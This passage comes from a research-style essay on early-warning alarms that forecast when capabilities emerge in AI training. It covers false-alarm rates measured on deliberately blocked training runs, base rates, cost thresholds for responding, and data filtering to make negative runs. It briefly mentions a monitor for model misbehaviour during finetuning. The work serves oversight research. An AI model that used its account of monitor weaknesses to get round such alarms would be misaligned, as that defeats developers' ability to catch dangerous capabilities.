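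Tasks can be censored in the same way. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by hand and labelled some of them flat, meaning that no model did better than chance. Eight of the 13 visual-reasoning tasks were flat. Such tasks are uncertain negatives for forecasts based on scale, because some other tasks were flat for every model until PaLM passed them. A forecaster who had predicted onset on one of those tasks before PaLM would have seemed to raise a false alarm.

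### A language built to trigger false alarms

Models trained so that they shouldn't gain the capability provide a clearer test for false alarms. Howe trained ten models on the usual artificial language with all the repetition removed, so they had no reason to learn to copy. Howe expected the precursor, attention to the preceding token, to form anyway and set off the alarm, but the highest score in any run was 0.061, below the alarm threshold of 0.10. Five single-layer models, which can't form the copying circuit, didn't set off the alarm either.

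These negative cases were easy because neither the precursor nor the capability was useful without repetition. Outside the repeated stretches, each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so looking further back didn't help a model predict the next one. The test therefore couldn't show what would happen if a model developed the precursor for some other purpose.

Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. The precursor now helped models predict the next token whether or not they could learn to copy. The original alarm went off in all ten runs where copying was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

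Ecology has a close parallel. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals but never go through a critical transition. More data from such a system wouldn't help, because something other than an approaching transition causes the signal.

Howe's solution was to require both the precursor and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying also briefly gave a false alarm in two of the ten runs where copying did appear. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In the other ten, it ranked the onsets in the right order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the combination before the runs, so it wasn't fitted to their results. However, it has been tested against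 only one cause of false alarms, and a language that rewarded both signs for unrelated reasons might still set it off.

#### What zero in 33 allows

The appropriate alarm raised no false alarms in 33 runs across all the manufactured negatives. If the true false-alarm rate were 10.6%, the chance of no false alarms in 33 runs would be 0.894 to the power of 33, or about 2.5%. By the standard used above for coverage, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to just over 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take about 72 runs without a false alarm, and lowering it to 1% would take nearly 370.

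This also assumes that the 33 runs are comparable. Only the ten runs in the trap language tested the combined alarm against a misleading precursor, and zero false alarms in ten runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested their misbehaviour monitor on 36 held-out finetuning runs, 12 of which stayed benign throughout. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 12, though with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%. It did flag some safe versions of models, but all of them came from runs that later became dangerous, so those flags were early warnings. There were few of them, and the median lead time was zero steps.

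### Quiet alarms that stop working

Howe's 466 grokking runs show that false alarms can be hard to suppress. Within one type of training, the method that combined several signals raised no false alarms on structurally blocked runs, partly because it ignored signs of progress while the overall size of the parameters was outside the range in which ordinary networks generalised. For the same reason, it failed when Howe intervened to hold the size outside that range in networks that generalised anyway.

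The simpler probe kept working after the interventions, but it did not account for parameter size and was prone to false alarms on blocked runs that resembled successful ones. A developer who tunes an alarm to prevent false positives may therefore make it less likely to work when the training method changes. Howe's alarm based on the mechanism of grokking avoided this trade-off on one task, but building such an alarm requires knowing why the capability appears.

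The probe with the 34,200-step warning, which had mostly been detecting the interventions, also went off on new structurally blocked runs.

On one set of runs, no method met Howe's limit of 5% false alarms. The blocked networks in this set had formed the complete internal structure but still couldn't generalise, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before onset. For example, if successful runs typically reach 0.6 on some measure just before onset and blocked runs reach 0.8, any threshold low enough to flag the successful runs also flags the blocked ones.

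Howe first fitted a method to a false-alarm limit with only one negative (a case where no capability appeared), and the result was meaningless. Howe later required at least five negatives on each side of every split. Even five is very few, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 30% would raise no false alarms on five negatives about 17% of the time.

#### An independent test

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured the same trade-off with a different alarm. They tracked how confident a network was in the correct answers and fitted a simple linear model to the recent changes. The alarm went off when the model fitted badly compared with its usual error in that run. They tested three versions on five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't:

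| Rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The first rule detected every onset and gave the longest warning, but it went off in 16 of the 17 runs, including 11 of the 12 with no onset. If those 12 runs had been left out, it would have looked like the best of the three rules. The second rule, which the researchers had chosen in advance, detected no onsets and raised no false alarms on another group of seeds, so even its error rates are unstable. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because training stopped after 6,000 steps and a few of the 12 runs might have grokked later.

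Wang and colleagues also report that a score based on the same measure ranks a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. A developer who saw only that number would not expect false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs.

### How many alarms are true

A developer who hears an alarm wants to know how likely the capability is to appear. That depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which it does. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of onsets and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, about the highest that Howe's 33 runs allow. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

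| Base rate of onset | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Share if the false-alarm rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 48% |

The alarm is equally good in every row. In Howe's main experiment, copying appeared in 30 runs and couldn't appear in 15, a base rate of 67% that Howe chose. The share of alarms that are true in an experiment like this is therefore a poor guide to the share a developer would see.

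In a famous case from weather forecasting, the American meteorologist John Finley published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884. He predicted a tornado in only 2.6% of the cases without one, but because tornadoes are rare, 72 of his 100 tornado predictions were wrong. His predictions were still informative. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research partnership, gives an odds ratio of about 45, meaning the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high when he predicted one as when he didn't.

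Researchers often don't report how many of a tool's alarms prove correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major studies of tools for predicting violence before trial usually report how well the tools rank people by risk, but rarely how many of the people flagged as high-risk go on to be violent.

Frequent checking leads to more false alarms. Computer-security researchers have known since 2000 that detecting rare intrusions requires a very low false-alarm rate, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors still have rates of around one in a hundred. Even at a rate of one in a thousand per check, an alarm has a 63% chance of going off by mistake at least once in 1,000 independent checks. Howe's rates are per run, which is more useful to a developer. But a developer watching for 50 capabilities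 in one run, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, could still expect up to five false alarms.

Nobody knows the base rate for frontier models. Glahn (2005) points out that records of tornado warnings are incomplete because they don't show how often forecasters correctly gave no warning. Records of capability forecasts likewise leave out the capabilities that nobody forecast and that didn't appear. The base rate also depends on the time period. Most skills that today's models lack may well appear eventually, but the chance that a particular one appears in the next training run could be small. Many false alarms about frontier capabilities will therefore be forecasts that were right about the capability but gave too early a date.

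### Where to set the threshold

Developers can respond to an alarm with a low probability if the response is cheap. Let F be the cost of responding when no capability appears, and M the extra cost of failing to respond when one does. If p is the probability of onset after an alarm, responding is worthwhile when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed onset would cost $200 million. Extra tests that cost $2 million are worthwhile if the probability that the capability will appear is above 1%, while a pause that costs $50 million is worthwhile only if it is above 20%. With a base rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probability after an alarm is about 8%, so the developer should run the tests but not pause. With a base rate of 10%, the probability after the same alarm is 50%, which justifies both.

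By the same reasoning, the loosest of the three rules that Wang and colleagues tested is the best on their 17 runs if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. But it raises only one fewer false alarm than responding to every run would, so it hardly seems worth using. The middle rule is the best if a miss is between 1.5 and five times as bad. If a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad, never responding is better than using any of the rules. The alarm is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow range of these ratios, and the range would move upwards if onsets were rarer.

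Missing a dangerous capability could easily be hundreds of times worse than the expense of a round of tests. This favours testing every model routinely over waiting for an alarm, at least until alarms get much better. Alarms make more sense for deciding on expensive responses, where false alarms matter more. False alarms also do more harm if staff get used to them and stop responding.

Boettiger and Hastings, in *Early warning signals of population collapse*, argue that policymakers should weigh the risk of false alarms against the risk of misses, and that researchers first have to measure both. An AI company that chooses its own threshold has an incentive to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it pays for every pause while other people may bear much of the harm from a miss.

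### Negative runs at the frontier

One objection is that no developer will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model designed to lack an important capability. Howe accepts that frontier developers have no such blocked copies of their models, but suggests that they build a library of blocked runs because the same methods could work at any scale.

The library could consist mostly of small models, which take so little compute to train that it would be practical to collect the 72 runs without a false alarm needed to put a 5% upper limit on the false-alarm rate. This works only for capabilities that small models can gain, and a method that raises no false alarms on small models may still raise them on large ones.

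Safety research already produces larger blocked models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on versions without documents related to biological threats. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with protein models of several sizes. It also cites a study of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. A developer that already filters its data for safety can use the resulting model to check forecasts for false alarms, without an extra training run.

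*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could later train a filtered model on the removed material fairly efficiently, without starting again. The developer could check that the forecast raises no alarm during the filtered run, then see whether it raises one before the capability appears in this second stage. The capability might emerge differently when the model sees that material last, so the second stage wouldn't be a perfect test.

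Filtering training data has limits as a way to produce negative runs, in which the model never gains the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering very large datasets is difficult because of the cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality. If the filter misses enough documents, the model may gain part of the capability, and an alarm would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false. A related technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. The resulting model lacks the capability, but the run does not count as a negative because the model learned the capability during training.

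Developers can also test an alarm on the records of their older models, many of which finished training without capabilities that later models gained. These records can show how often the alarm would have wrongly predicted that a capability would appear before the end of a run, which is the mistake most likely to lead to an unnecessary pause. Because the runs are budget-censored, they can't show whether the alarm would stay silent on a model that could never gain the capability.
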